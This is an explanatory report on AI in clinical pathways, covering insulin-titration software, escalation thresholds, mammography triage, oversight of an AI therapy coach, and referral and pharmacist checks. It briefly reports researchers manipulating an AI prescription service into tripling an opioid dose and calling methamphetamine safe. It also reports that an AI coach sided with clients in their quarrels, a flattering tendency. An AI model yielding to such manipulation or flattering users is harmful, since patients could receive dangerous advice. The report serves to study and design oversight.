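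The man reports his readings, doses, meals and symptoms by voice, chat or keypad, or connects a glucose meter. His readings average 165 over the first three mornings, so the app tells him to take 22 units. Three days later it repeats the calculation. Once his average is 120, the dose stays the same.

One morning his reading is 62. Following the plan, the app tells him to eat something sweet and lowers his next dose. It can lower the dose every day, but repeated reductions trigger a review by the clinician. This review is sensible because a falling need for insulin can mean he is eating less or his kidneys are getting worse.

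Later he reports blurred vision. If the plan covers that symptom, the app follows the plan, which may mean a lower dose. If it doesn't, the app locks and tells him to seek medical attention. UpDoc does not try to diagnose the symptom. A nurse might recognise it as harmless, so this design will send some people to a doctor unnecessarily, but it keeps the app from raising insulin in someone who has just become ill in a way the plan doesn't cover.

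By default, UpDoc changes a dose by no more than 20 per cent at a time, although the clinician can set a different limit. Four increases of 20 per cent, one every three days, would double a dose in 12 days, so a maximum dose is needed as well as a limit on each change.

### The 2023 trial

Nayak and colleagues tested an earlier system of this kind at four Stanford primary care clinics between March 2021 and December 2022. It ran on an Amazon smart speaker and followed fixed rules drawn from US endocrinology guidelines. Each patient's clinician chose the starting dose, target range and titration instructions. The researchers screened 330 people and enrolled 32. Half of them checked in with the speaker for about two minutes every day for eight weeks, while the other half's clinicians adjusted their insulin as usual.

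The speaker group took a median of 15 days to reach the optimal dose. The median in the usual-care group was more than 56 days, because fewer than half reached the optimal dose before the trial ended. By the end, 81 per cent of the speaker group had their blood sugar under control, compared with 25 per cent of the usual-care group.

The system changed doses an average of 7.3 times per patient, compared with 1.6 times under usual care. Nayak and colleagues attribute the result to these frequent changes and to patients' adherence to the protocol, so the system did not need better judgment than a physician. The trial supports delegating a rule that clinicians already trust but rarely have time to apply, but it provides little evidence for letting an AI choose the rule.

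Neither group had a severe episode of low blood sugar. The speaker group had 11 milder episodes, and the system reduced the dose in response to each. The usual-care group logged 10. The groups were too small to establish safety. Even if each patient had a one-in-six chance of a severe episode over eight weeks, a group of 16 would have none about one time in twenty. Some usual-care patients kept incomplete logs, so they may have had unrecorded mild episodes. Average blood sugar rose in the usual-care group, and Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that this could exaggerate the system's benefit.

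Clinicians remained involved. Patients in both groups averaged 1.3 diabetes visits, so the system produced more dose changes without reducing visits. Within eight weeks, clinicians also went back to the portal and changed the plan for four of the 16 patients using the speaker. Three changes were to settings such as the target range or maximum dose, and one was a dose increase. The need for these corrections is a good argument for an early review date.

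### What the FDA cleared

The FDA cleared UpDoc on December 23, 2025, through its 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For UpDoc, that device was d-Nav, an insulin-dose calculator. The Hospitalist describes earlier clearances for BlueStar, another program that adjusts insulin doses.

The new element was the conversation with the patient. The company announced the product only in June 2026, and HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026) attributes to the company the claim that it was the first of its kind. The law firm Steptoe explains in *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* that a language model talks to the patient while a locked algorithm calculates the dose. The regulatory consultancy Innolitics, in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled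 Device Confirmed*, thinks this narrow, well-controlled use is probably why the FDA accepted the 510(k) route.

The clearance covers adults with type 2 diabetes and 14 insulin products. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* rules out use in type 1 diabetes. UpDoc is less restricted than d-Nav in some respects. It can raise doses of some insulins every three days, while d-Nav raises doses at most once a week. The symptom lock and the review after repeated reductions are meant to offset this.

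The manufacturer tested the software, its cybersecurity and whether people could use it safely, but did no clinical testing for the clearance. The closest clinical evidence is the Stanford trial, to which Innolitics traces the product. That trial tested a rules-based speaker, so it supports the dosing method and the daily check-ins better than it supports a language model's ability to hold the conversation.

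The FDA also approved a list of changes that the company may make later without a new submission. The company may alter the default target range, the number of readings in an average, the maximum dose a clinician can enter, and the definitions of symptoms. The dosing logic must stay deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same dose. The company must also tell users about changes, which matters because a clinician who accepts the default settings is relying on the company's judgement for part of the rule.

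UpDoc gives instructions but leaves the patient to decide what to inject, whereas SmartAdjust, which the FDA has separately cleared, automates insulin dosing in type 2 diabetes. The patient's ability to refuse a dose is an additional check, though not necessarily a good one. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a trial of an adaptive calculator for mealtime insulin in type 1 diabetes. Patients accepted 78.7 per cent of its recommendations, compared with 93.5 per cent of those from a standard calculator, and their blood sugar control was no better. Their caution may have prevented some bad doses or kept them from benefiting from good ones.

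### Protocols that people run

The most useful benchmark for an AI that renews prescriptions would be how often nurses and pharmacists working under standing orders make errors, and what they notice that the protocol doesn't cover. Studies of related tasks are only a rough guide to either.

Human prescribers already make many errors. A study of twenty UK hospitals found errors in 6.3 per cent of the items that doctors ordered for patients going home, according to *The incidence and severity of errors in pharmacist-written discharge medication orders*. That paper concludes that pharmacists can write such orders safely, but calls for larger studies of how much their errors affect patients. Discharge orders often involve new or changed drugs, so renewing a stable prescription should be easier.

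*Improving Refill Adherence in Medicare Patients* describes a pilot in which patients requested refills by text message. Eight pharmacy staff together processed 40 to 50 requests an hour, or roughly one every ten minutes per person. Staff informally estimated that the system had let them double their monthly refills. That estimate concerned processing requests, not deciding whether patients should stay on their medicines.

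People also depart from written rules, sometimes for good reasons. *The Practice Guidelines for Multidose Drug Dispensing Need Revision* examined a service that packs all of a patient's medicines into bags. When pharmacists found formal problems with prescriptions, they corrected 40 per cent before dispensing, but filled 54 per cent even though they were invalid. The paper suggests they did this because stopping an order meant stopping every drug in the bag, and patients usually had only a few days' supply left. The law allowed an emergency refill, but only once per prescription and only until someone could reach the prescriber.

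Software that enforced the rule exactly would have left some of those patients without medicine, but copying what the pharmacists did would have meant breaking the law thousands of times if enough patients used it. A better pathway would explicitly allow an exception, such as one short supply of a low-risk drug while a clinician sorts out the paperwork. Before automating a protocol, clinics should find out how their staff actually use it, because workarounds often show what the written version lacks.

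### An automation scope of practice

A clinical pathway governs treatment, but it does not necessarily record how much authority the software has, who granted it or on what evidence. Liu and Liu want each deployment to have an automation scope of practice, which would record this. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) explains how a hospital could draw one up.

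A hospital would begin by dividing a workflow into tasks and giving each one a tier. The tier depends on the task's clinical risk and urgency, how easily someone can verify the result, and how much the task relies on a physician's knowledge of the context. Tier 0 tasks, such as final diagnosis or chemotherapy dosing, stay with physicians. In tier 1, the AI drafts or summarises. In tier 2, it offers analysis, such as a warning about a drug interaction, which a clinician must accept before anyone acts on it. In tier 3, it may act within predefined rules, with an audit trail and criteria for handing cases to a person.

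The hospital then checks for reasons to apply a stricter tier, such as severe or irreversible harm, an unstable patient or unreliable data. It also decides who may act on the output and who must supervise. Liu and Liu later added an "autonomy safety case", which links the granted authority to evidence from the particular deployment and to the remaining risks.

For lisinopril, the document might permit one version of the chatbot to renew existing doses for patients who meet the pathway's criteria. It would identify the committee that gave permission, the supervised renewals the committee examined and the person who can withdraw permission. It might also require physicians to resume signing off on renewals whenever the laboratory system is unavailable. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* would have the document also list the software tools the AI may use and the source of any evidence it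 retrieves. In Kallur's summary, the AMA's voluntary framework also directs providers to assign accountability based on each participant's authority, control and knowledge of the risks.

Clinicians need to know what is in such a document. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes "automation surprise", in which a clinician discovers that software has sent a message or submitted a form without their direction. Even if the action was correct, a clinician who does not know what the software is allowed to do cannot reliably supervise it.

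The tiers are open to interpretation. Pan and colleagues put treatment selection in tier 0 and give mostly administrative examples for tier 3, such as reminders and follow-up appointments. An insulin change within a clinician's plan could count as treatment selection, or as the next step in a treatment the clinician has already chosen. UpDoc is designed around the second reading. Pan and colleagues intend their examples for local adaptation, so two hospitals could reasonably classify the same change differently. They acknowledge that there is no prospective evidence yet that the scheme helps patients, and that keeping the document current takes work, including version control and periodic review.

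### Where pathways break

Most pathways cover one condition, but many patients have several. Suppose the man with diabetes also has lung disease, and another doctor prescribes a week of steroid tablets. Steroids raise blood sugar, so the app increases his insulin every three days, as the plan permits. When he finishes the tablets, his blood sugar falls and his insulin dose is too high, even though each increase was within the limit. The app will lower the dose after a low reading, but that is too late to prevent the first one. Adding steroids to the exclusions would deal with this case, but a pathway that excluded every complication would leave out many of the patients who most need frequent adjustments.

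Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare*, call the general problem contextual blindness, in which systems optimise for common patterns and miss what is particular to a patient. In Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, the physician Rajiva Gupta similarly notes that illnesses coexist, drugs interact and patients want different things from treatment. He supports limited autonomy for AI within boundaries that clinicians set.

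Even a good exclusion fails if the patient's record is wrong. In one US emergency department, medication histories were 94.1 per cent accurate when pharmacy technicians took them and 57.8 per cent when nurses did, according to *What is the evidence that a pharmacy team working in an acute or emergency medicine department improves outcomes for patients*. Most of the discrepancies were omissions, which are dangerous for a pathway because a missing drug looks the same as a drug the patient doesn't take. In *Decreasing Prescriber Errors in a Tertiary Care Pediatric Intensive Care Unit*, staff traced multiple medication errors in children with complex conditions to inaccurate lists of their home medicines, so the hospital let doctors order an independent medication history from a pharmacist.

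Records can also go out of date while the software is working. An agent might read a normal potassium result in the morning and send a renewal in the afternoon, after a dangerous new result has arrived. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes this as acting for "a patient who no longer exists". A quick second reading of the record immediately before sending the order would catch this. It would not help if the last blood test was too old, so the lisinopril pathway needs a maximum age for each result.

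A mistake about eligibility is worse than a mistake about one dose, because every later step depends on it. Some adults with type 1 diabetes are first diagnosed with type 2. If a clinician enrols one of them in UpDoc, the app will adjust their doses within limits meant for type 2. However, eligibility is also the easiest check for a clinic to do thoroughly, because a clinician can spend fifteen minutes confirming the diagnosis once, before months of automated dose changes. A renewal service that lets its chatbot judge eligibility loses this advantage unless someone independently checks the facts behind the judgement.

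Guidelines change too, and software keeps applying the old ones until somebody updates it. TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* reports that the AMA wants audits of AI-driven clinical review tools when models, training data or guidelines change significantly, as well as comprehensive annual reviews. The audits after changes matter more for safety, because with an annual review alone, a clinic could apply a withdrawn recommendation for almost a year while every renewal still complied with the pathway. The clinic also has to find patients whose individual plans still contain the old limits.

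All of this assumes that the software follows the rule, but a language model may not, even when its instructions contain the rule word for word. In March 2026, researchers manipulated an AI prescription service into tripling an opioid dose and labelling methamphetamine as safe, according to *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026), a Los Angeles Times opinion piece by an emergency physician who has joined an AI company. Ordinary code outside the model should therefore enforce dose limits, so that no conversation can change them.

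UpDoc does this for doses, but the language model can still pass on bad information. Xie and colleagues warn that an error in one component can spread through the others and become hard to trace. If the man says his blood sugar is 58 and the model records 158, the algorithm will calculate correctly from the wrong number, and he won't be told to eat something sweet. The app could reduce this risk by repeating each reading and asking him to confirm it. A connected meter would avoid spoken readings, but he would still have to report his symptoms.

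## Escalation to a clinician and referral to a specialist

When the software in a clinical pathway reaches a stopping condition, someone has to take over. In escalation, the AI hands a case to a clinician instead of acting, as Utah's renewal chatbot does when a request needs more attention. In referral, a clinician or a program sends the patient to another service, usually a specialist, for examination or treatment. Both protect patients only if the AI picks out the right ones and someone sees them in time.

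### How an escalation rule works

For the lisinopril renewal, software might give each request a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the patient's answers, test results and other medicines. The clinic sets a threshold, say 50, and every request at or above it goes to a person. The clinic has to specify who that person is, such as the nurse in charge of renewals that day, and set a response time, such as four working hours. If the rule is only "refer to a clinician", cases can sit in a shared inbox that everyone assumes somebody else is reading.

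The rule should also cover what happens while the patient waits. A woman with two tablets left could get a week's supply while the nurse looks into her case. If she reports a swollen tongue, a rare but dangerous reaction to lisinopril, the chatbot should tell her to stop the drug and get emergency care at once.

Some systems score uncertainty, the chance that the AI's own answer is wrong, instead of the patient's risk. An AI can be quite certain that a patient is in danger, or unsure about something trivial, so a clinic may want separate thresholds for uncertainty and risk. In *Explainability and Human Oversight for AI-Generated Exercise Guidance in Digital Healthcare*, Pan, Huang and colleagues (2026) suggest that services decide before launch which recommendations the AI may release, which a professional must confirm and which trigger escalation or referral. They offer this as a concept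 that still needs testing.

### Missed and needless escalations

A missed escalation is a case that needed a clinician but that the AI handled alone. A needless escalation is a case that the AI handed over but could have handled safely. Suppose 10,000 patients ask for renewals and 100 of them need a clinician. The counts below are invented.

| Score that triggers escalation | Cases escalated | Needless escalations | Missed escalations |
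|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| 50 or more | 580 | 500 | 20 |
| 20 or more | 2,090 | 2,000 | 10 |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 50 finds another 30 patients who need a clinician, but adds about 13 needless escalations for each. Lowering it again, to 20, finds only ten more and adds 150 needless escalations for each. A clinic might still choose the lowest threshold, since an overlooked high potassium level can kill. But if its nurses can handle only 600 cases, that threshold leaves urgent patients waiting behind hundreds who are fine.

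Researchers in breast screening have measured this trade-off on real images. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* describes a study by Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues in which AI removed the lowest-risk mammograms before a radiologist saw them. At a cautious threshold, this cut the workload by 17 per cent and excluded 1 per cent of the examinations showing cancer. A higher threshold would have cut the workload further but excluded more of these examinations.

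### When the AI is confidently wrong

The ten patients still missing from the table's bottom row all score below 20. One could be the woman with the unrecorded ibuprofen, whose score is 5 because all the data the software has on her look normal. The clinic would have to escalate nearly everyone to reach her by lowering the threshold.

An escalation rule can catch only errors that raise the score. When the AI makes a mistake because it is missing a fact, the score is usually calculated without that fact too. As a result, the AI is most likely to act alone in some of the cases where a clinician would help most.

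Clinics can check whether a model's risk scores are calibrated. For example, about 1 per cent of the patients with a predicted risk of 1 per cent should turn out to need a clinician. This check is worth doing, but a model can pass it on average while scoring one group of patients far too low. People who take unrecorded painkillers could easily be such a group, and nobody can check them separately without knowing who they are.

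Some triggers should therefore bypass the score, as the symptom lock in the UpDoc insulin app does. Patients should also be able to ask for a person without first having to show that they need one. Missed escalations never reach a clinician, so a clinic can count them only by examining some of the cases that the AI did not escalate.

### Which mammograms need a second reader

European breast screening programmes generally have two radiologists read every mammogram. This practice, called double reading, is re-performance without AI, since one human repeats another's work. In Germany, the two read independently and a consensus conference may settle difficult cases, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Radiologists in such programmes look at hundreds of images a week, most of them normal, and many countries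 have too few radiologists.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which images need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10, as Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2 per cent scored 10.

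The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists were supposed to turn these marks on only after reading the image themselves. They could send any difficult case to a consensus meeting. The software failed on 342 examinations, which then received standard reading. A renewal service could similarly send requests to a person whenever its scoring system is down.

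The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The interval cancer counts below come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

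| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms (recalled, no cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI-supported screening found 29 per cent more cancers with 44.2 per cent fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the gain in detection was smaller and not statistically significant among the first 80,033 women. Hernström and colleagues think the radiologists may have got better at working with the AI as the trial went on.

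The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20 per cent more interval cancers with the AI-supported procedure than with double reading. They observed 12 per cent fewer, with a margin of error from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The procedure therefore passed the test, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", matches the observed count but overstates the statistical evidence.

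Screening also found 76 additional cancers, but interval cancers fell by only 11. Chance may explain part of this gap, though interval cancers should have fallen further if most of the additional cancers had been about to cause symptoms. Some were probably slower-growing cancers that the next screening would have caught, and a few might never have caused harm. Reassuringly, most were small invasive cancers, and the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless, did not increase. Later screening rounds would make the reasons for the gap clearer.

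A radiologist read every image in MASAI, so the trial supports using AI to decide where a second human check is worth the effort, but it provides little evidence about images that no human sees. The trial also used AI both to assign readers and to mark suspicious spots. Removing a reader is unlikely to uncover more cancers, so the gain in detection probably came from the scores and marks.

Showing radiologists the score also carries a risk. Hernström and colleagues showed it hoping that readers would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk images and look harder at high-risk ones. But if the AI gives a cancer a low score, only one radiologist reads the image instead of two, and that radiologist has seen the low score. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment often followed wrong suggestions. In MASAI, screening found fewer invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, in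 the AI-supported group than in the other group (31 against 40). The difference may well be due to chance, and an earlier study did not find that AI gives these cancers low scores, but a clinic that adopts this procedure should monitor how well it detects them.

The readers often overruled the AI when it gave a high score. They were told to recall women in the top 1 per cent of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9 per cent of these women.

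The ScreenTrustCAD trial compared standard double reading with one radiologist plus AI, and with AI alone. Both alternatives met the trial's standard for detecting cancer at a rate no worse than double reading, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The review advises against using a pooled result from ScreenTrustCAD, MASAI and a Korean study, because the three tested different things.

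### AI coaching between therapy sessions

Grow Therapy, which connects patients in the United States with therapists, offers an AI coach for patients to use between sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company supervised 352,649 conversations over about ten months. Clinicians were on the loop, meaning they oversaw the AI without reading each reply, and the company organised its safeguards in three layers.

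Before launch, psychologists wrote instructions that forbid the AI coach to diagnose, change a treatment plan, recommend medicines or handle a crisis. Staff then tested it on simulated clients. One asked for help with anxiety and only gradually revealed that they were taking extra doses of a prescribed drug.

During each conversation, a second language model checks the client's messages for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts, psychotic symptoms or violence from a partner. If the concern is mild, the coach asks about the client's safety and suggests sources of help. If it is serious, the system pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line number and notifies the client's own therapist, who decides whether to restore access. This escalation rule is fairly complete, since it specifies who is notified and gives the client something to do in the meantime. However, Scult and colleagues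 report no response times, and a therapist may be asleep when the notification arrives.

After each conversation, another model scores it for qualities such as empathy, safety and effectiveness. Psychologists and clinical social workers read a subset. They prioritize safety alerts, read a larger share of low-scoring and unusually long conversations, and add a random sample of unflagged ones.

The reviews led to two changes. Clinicians noticed that the system was sending clients with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources they did not need, so the company adjusted the threshold. Needless escalations waste clinicians' time and interrupt people who are already distressed. Reviewers also found that the coach tended to take the client's side in quarrels with other people, which the company traced partly to how much of the earlier conversation the model was using. Scult and colleagues write that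 both changes worked and that the new threshold did not make the system worse at detecting genuine concerns, but they give no figures.

The paper reports that reviewers confirmed poor quality about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones, and concludes that the flags captured a substantial proportion of the problems. Whether this is right depends on what share of conversations the system flagged, which the paper doesn't give. If it flagged 5 per cent, those conversations would contain only about 17 per cent of all the poor ones. If it flagged 20 per cent, they would contain half.

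Missed danger is even harder to measure than poor quality. If one unflagged conversation in 10,000 involved a suicidal client whom the system overlooked, there would have been about 35 such conversations during the ten months, yet a random sample of 1,000 would most likely contain none. Some of these clients may also have typed nothing alarming, and neither the safety model nor a human reader could identify them from the text. To count these cases, researchers would have to follow clients afterwards, for instance through their therapists or hospital records. The paper includes no such follow-up and does not give the size or results of its random sample.

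Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises it and the fifth collaborates with it on research. Their paper is useful as a detailed account of how a company can run layered oversight on a large scale, but it does not include the numbers a clinic would need to judge whether the oversight is good enough.

### From a retinal photograph to a specialist visit

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is the main cause of blindness among working-age adults, but treatment can often prevent blindness if the disease is found early. Screening for it was also an early use of autonomous AI. Staff at an ordinary diabetes clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and a program reports whether disease is present without a clinician reading the images. If the program reports disease, the patient needs to get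 an appointment with an eye specialist and attend it, and may then need treatment.

The first such system approved in the United States detected 87 per cent of adults with diabetic eye disease and correctly cleared 91 per cent of those without it, according to Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*. In an earlier study of young people, the figures were 85.7 and 79.3 per cent.

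Wolf and colleagues ran a randomised trial, ACCESS, to see whether AI eye examinations got more young people examined. It included 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes who had not had an eye examination in the previous six months. One group had the AI examination during their diabetes visit. The other received a referral to an eye-care provider and a scripted explanation of why the examination mattered. All 81 people in the AI group completed the examination, compared with 18 of 82 in the referral group within six months.

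The large contrast is unsurprising, since patients in the AI group only had to stay in the building, but it matters because even an excellent specialist can't detect disease in the 78 per cent of patients who never turn up. A somewhat less accurate test that everyone takes may well find more disease.

The AI flagged 25 of its 81 patients, and 16 of those 25 (64 per cent) saw an eye-care provider within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22 per cent in the referral group. But the flagged patients had just heard that they had signs of eye disease, while the referral group knew only that they were due for a check. Slightly fewer people saw a provider in the AI group (16) than in the referral group (18), and none of those 18 had diabetic eye disease.

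Many of the 25 did not have the disease either. A retina specialist who reviewed the images estimated that the AI had detected every case and correctly cleared 78.9 per cent of healthy patients. Those rates imply that about ten had the disease and 15 were false alarms. That many false alarms may be acceptable when the consequence is an eye examination that all of these patients were supposed to have anyway. The system did not have FDA clearance for this age group, and the paper lists its maker, Digital Diagnostics, among the authors' affiliations.

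### Whether patients keep the appointment

*Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) gathers six studies that compared attendance at follow-up appointments with and without AI screening.

| Setting | What the comparison group received | Attended after AI screening | Attended in comparison group |
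|---|---|---|---|
| US diabetes clinic for young people (ACCESS) | Referral without a screening result | 64% | 22% |
| US primary care | Referral without a screening result, in earlier years | 55.4% | 18.7% |
| US remote screening programme | Human grading | 35.5% | 12.0% |
| Rwanda | Result after three to five days | 51.5% | 39.6% |
| China | Human grading | 77.8% | 58.4% |
| Thailand | Human grading | 89.1% | 70.9% or 77.3% |

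Across the studies reviewed by Leigh and colleagues, attendance was about 24 percentage points higher with AI, but they rate the certainty of this evidence as low. The studies varied widely, and in several of them patients screened with AI also got extra help, such as a phone call to book the appointment or a text-message reminder. The review also gives two different figures for the Thai comparison group.

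The Rwandan trial isolates the effect of speed better than the other studies do. AI decided who needed a referral in both groups, but half of the patients heard the result on the spot and the other half heard it after three to five days, once a human had graded the images. The faster result raised attendance by about 12 percentage points. A human grader in the clinic could have provided the same benefit, but few clinics have one. Nearly half of the patients who got an immediate result still had not attended a year later.

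Other evidence suggests that speed matters. Wolf and colleagues cite a study in which follow-up rose from 35 to 72 per cent when patients received the diagnosis at the clinic. They write that follow-up can be as low as 5 to 30 per cent after conventional remote screening. Yet most economic models of AI eye screening ignore attendance or assume that it is the same with and without AI, according to *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*. The review suggests that this may make AI look less cost-effective than it is. The omission could also lead a health service to budget for cameras and software but not for the staff who telephone patients.

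### Where the hand-over fails

An escalation can fail because no clinician is free. This is most likely at night, in understaffed clinics and in poorer countries, which is also where an AI that works alone looks most attractive. A clinic should count the hours its clinicians have for escalated cases before it chooses a threshold for escalation. It also needs a second recipient for any case that the first has not opened in time. If it has neither enough clinician hours nor a second recipient, it should restrict the AI to patients who can safely wait.

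Specialist queues cause a similar problem later in the process, and AI can make them longer. If 100 of 1,000 adults with diabetes have eye disease, an AI with the adult accuracy figures above would refer 87 people with the disease and 81 without it. Several programmes in the review also referred patients whose photographs were too poor to read. If 30 per cent of images were unreadable, referrals would rise from 168 to about 420, and most of the additional patients would not have eye disease.

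That proportion is realistic. The share of unreadable images was 29.4 per cent in the US primary care study, 35.0 per cent in the US remote screening programme and 58.3 per cent in Thailand. Escalating an image that the AI cannot read is the right choice for that patient and much safer than guessing, but taking a better photograph is cheaper. Some programmes use drops to widen the pupil, which takes a few minutes in the clinic and may spare the patient a specialist visit.

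Many referrals fail without anyone noticing. A referral is closed only when the clinic that sent it learns what the specialist found, or that the patient has decided not to go. Until then, "referred" in the record means only that somebody sent a message. In the US primary care study, 32.6 per cent of patients had attended after three months and 55.4 per cent after twelve. Someone has to be responsible for a list of open referrals, with dates by which each patient should have an appointment and the specialist's report should have arrived. Software could keep the list and send reminders, but a person has to decide what to do about a patient who doesn't respond.

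Wolf and colleagues mention understandable reasons for patients not going, such as confusion about whether the examination is necessary, the time it takes and the difficulty of getting there. The nine young people in ACCESS who did not follow up were more likely to be Black and to have Medicaid, public insurance for people with low incomes, though the numbers were too small to be conclusive. In *Barriers and Determinants of Referral Adherence in AI-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, a pilot in Punjab, India, researchers telephoned older patients a month after AI screening to ask whether they had gone to the district hospital, then interviewed those who hadn't. A clinic could routinely make the same call and book the appointment during it.

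### Patients who never enter the referral network

All these remedies help only patients whom the AI has flagged. At the 87 per cent detection rate, the AI would flag 87 of 100 adults with diabetic eye disease. At the 64 per cent attendance in ACCESS, 56 of those 87 would see a specialist, and 31 would know about the problem but not go. The AI would miss the other 13, who would go home with a negative result.

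In this example, the clinic would gain more by improving attendance than by buying a better algorithm. Raising attendance to 85 per cent would bring 74 people to a specialist, while raising detection to 95 per cent would bring 61. The clinic has a list of the 31 people who stay away, so a nurse can call them. The 13 people the algorithm misses get no reminder, and no specialist has a chance to correct the mistake. They may also ignore blurred vision for longer because a clinic has told them that their eyes are fine. Unless someone checks a sample of negative results, their best chance of being diagnosed is at the next screening.

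Attendance figures usually leave out patients whom the AI misses, because researchers divide the number who attended by the number whom the AI flagged. An AI that flagged only the most advanced disease could even score better on this measure, since people with obvious symptoms have more reason to go. *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*, the protocol for a randomised trial, uses a stricter main outcome, which is the share of all people with true referable disease who attend the eye clinic within eight weeks. Certified graders in the UK read every image to identify these people, according to the trial's registry entry on MedPath. A patient whom the AI misses therefore counts as a failure, as does one who is referred but doesn't attend.

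## Pharmacist review of AI prescriptions

A pharmacist has to release a prescription whether a person or an AI wrote it, so supporters of AI renewals can point to a check that already exists. By contrast, a patient whose eye disease an AI misses may go home without another professional looking at the image. How much the pharmacist's check protects patients depends largely on what information the pharmacist can see and how much time they have.

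### From the order to the counter

Suppose the chatbot has renewed lisinopril for the woman with the sore knee. The order arrives electronically at her pharmacy, where a technician matches it to her file and bills her insurer. The pharmacy's software then checks for drug interactions, duplicate drugs, allergies and unusual doses. It raises no alert, because the ibuprofen she bought at the supermarket is not in her file.

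Next, the pharmacist decides whether the order makes sense for this patient. *Prescribing Errors and Pharmacist Interventions in Paediatric Primary Health Care* describes how pharmacists at a Saudi health centre do this for children. They consult a reference work, recalculate the dose and apply clinical judgement. Recalculating the dose repeats a small part of the prescribing work, but the pharmacist has little to recalculate when the order is a renewal of the same tablet for an adult.

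A pharmacist who suspects a problem can call the prescriber, hold the order or refuse to fill it. Otherwise, staff count out the tablets and the pharmacist compares them with the order. That comparison catches the pharmacy's own mistakes, such as using the wrong bottle, but not the prescriber's.

When the woman picks up her tablets, the pharmacist may ask what else she takes. This conversation is the best chance of discovering the ibuprofen, but it may never happen if she sends her husband, uses the drive-through or has the tablets posted. State laws also differ on whether pharmacists must offer counselling or only ask if the patient has questions, according to CJR's *How The Chicago Tribune used ‘rock-solid science’ to shake up pharmacies* (2017).

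### What the pharmacist can see

The table shows the usual position in the United States, though pharmacies vary.

| Information | Community pharmacist | Hospital or clinic pharmacist with the record |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines from the same pharmacy | Yes | If the record lists them |
| Medicines from other pharmacies | Partly: controlled drugs, and conflicts that the insurer's system flags | If the record lists them |
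| Diagnosis | Rarely | Yes |
| Kidney and potassium results | Rarely | Yes |
| Supermarket painkillers | Only by asking | Only by asking, unless someone has recorded them |
| Today's blood pressure | Can measure it | Can measure it or look it up |

David Nau, a professor of pharmacy at Ohio Northern University, points out in Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) that a pharmacist can take the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, while the chatbot can't. He also says pharmacists know all the medicines dispensed to the patient, which is true only if the patient uses one pharmacy.

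Access to the record helps a great deal but does not solve every problem. *Medication errors with electronic prescribing (eP)* (Savage, Cornford and colleagues, 2010) describes an English hospital where pharmacists reviewed prescriptions daily on a system linked to laboratory data. Staff learned of one patient's regular eye drops only when she mentioned them to a pharmacist, two months into her stay. Hospital pharmacists also don't all see the same information. At a Glasgow hospital described by Hospital Pharmacy Europe, pharmacists in the dispensary had less information than those on the wards.

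Missing laboratory results matter especially for renewals. *Economic analysis of the prevalence and clinical and economic burden* (Elliott, Camacho and Faria, 2020) estimated error rates for human prescribers in England. On its figures, 10,000 repeat prescriptions in primary care would involve about 420 prescribing errors, of which three or four could cause severe harm. There would also be about 176 monitoring errors, such as an overdue blood test, of which about 29 could. A community pharmacist has a reasonable chance of noticing a wrong dose, but without access to laboratory results will not know that nobody has tested the patient's potassium for two years.

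### How many errors pharmacists catch

To calculate a catch rate, researchers have to count the errors pharmacists missed as well as those they found, but much of the data from pharmacies covers only the errors found. *Detection and Prevention of Medication Errors by the Network of Sentinel Pharmacies* analysed 1,394 errors reported by community pharmacies in Catalonia, of which 71.9 per cent did not reach the patient. This isn't a catch rate, because errors that nobody noticed were not reported. Research on pharmacies' own mistakes has a similar weakness. The review *Medication errors in community pharmacies* found 18 studies of dispensing errors that did not specify a denominator.

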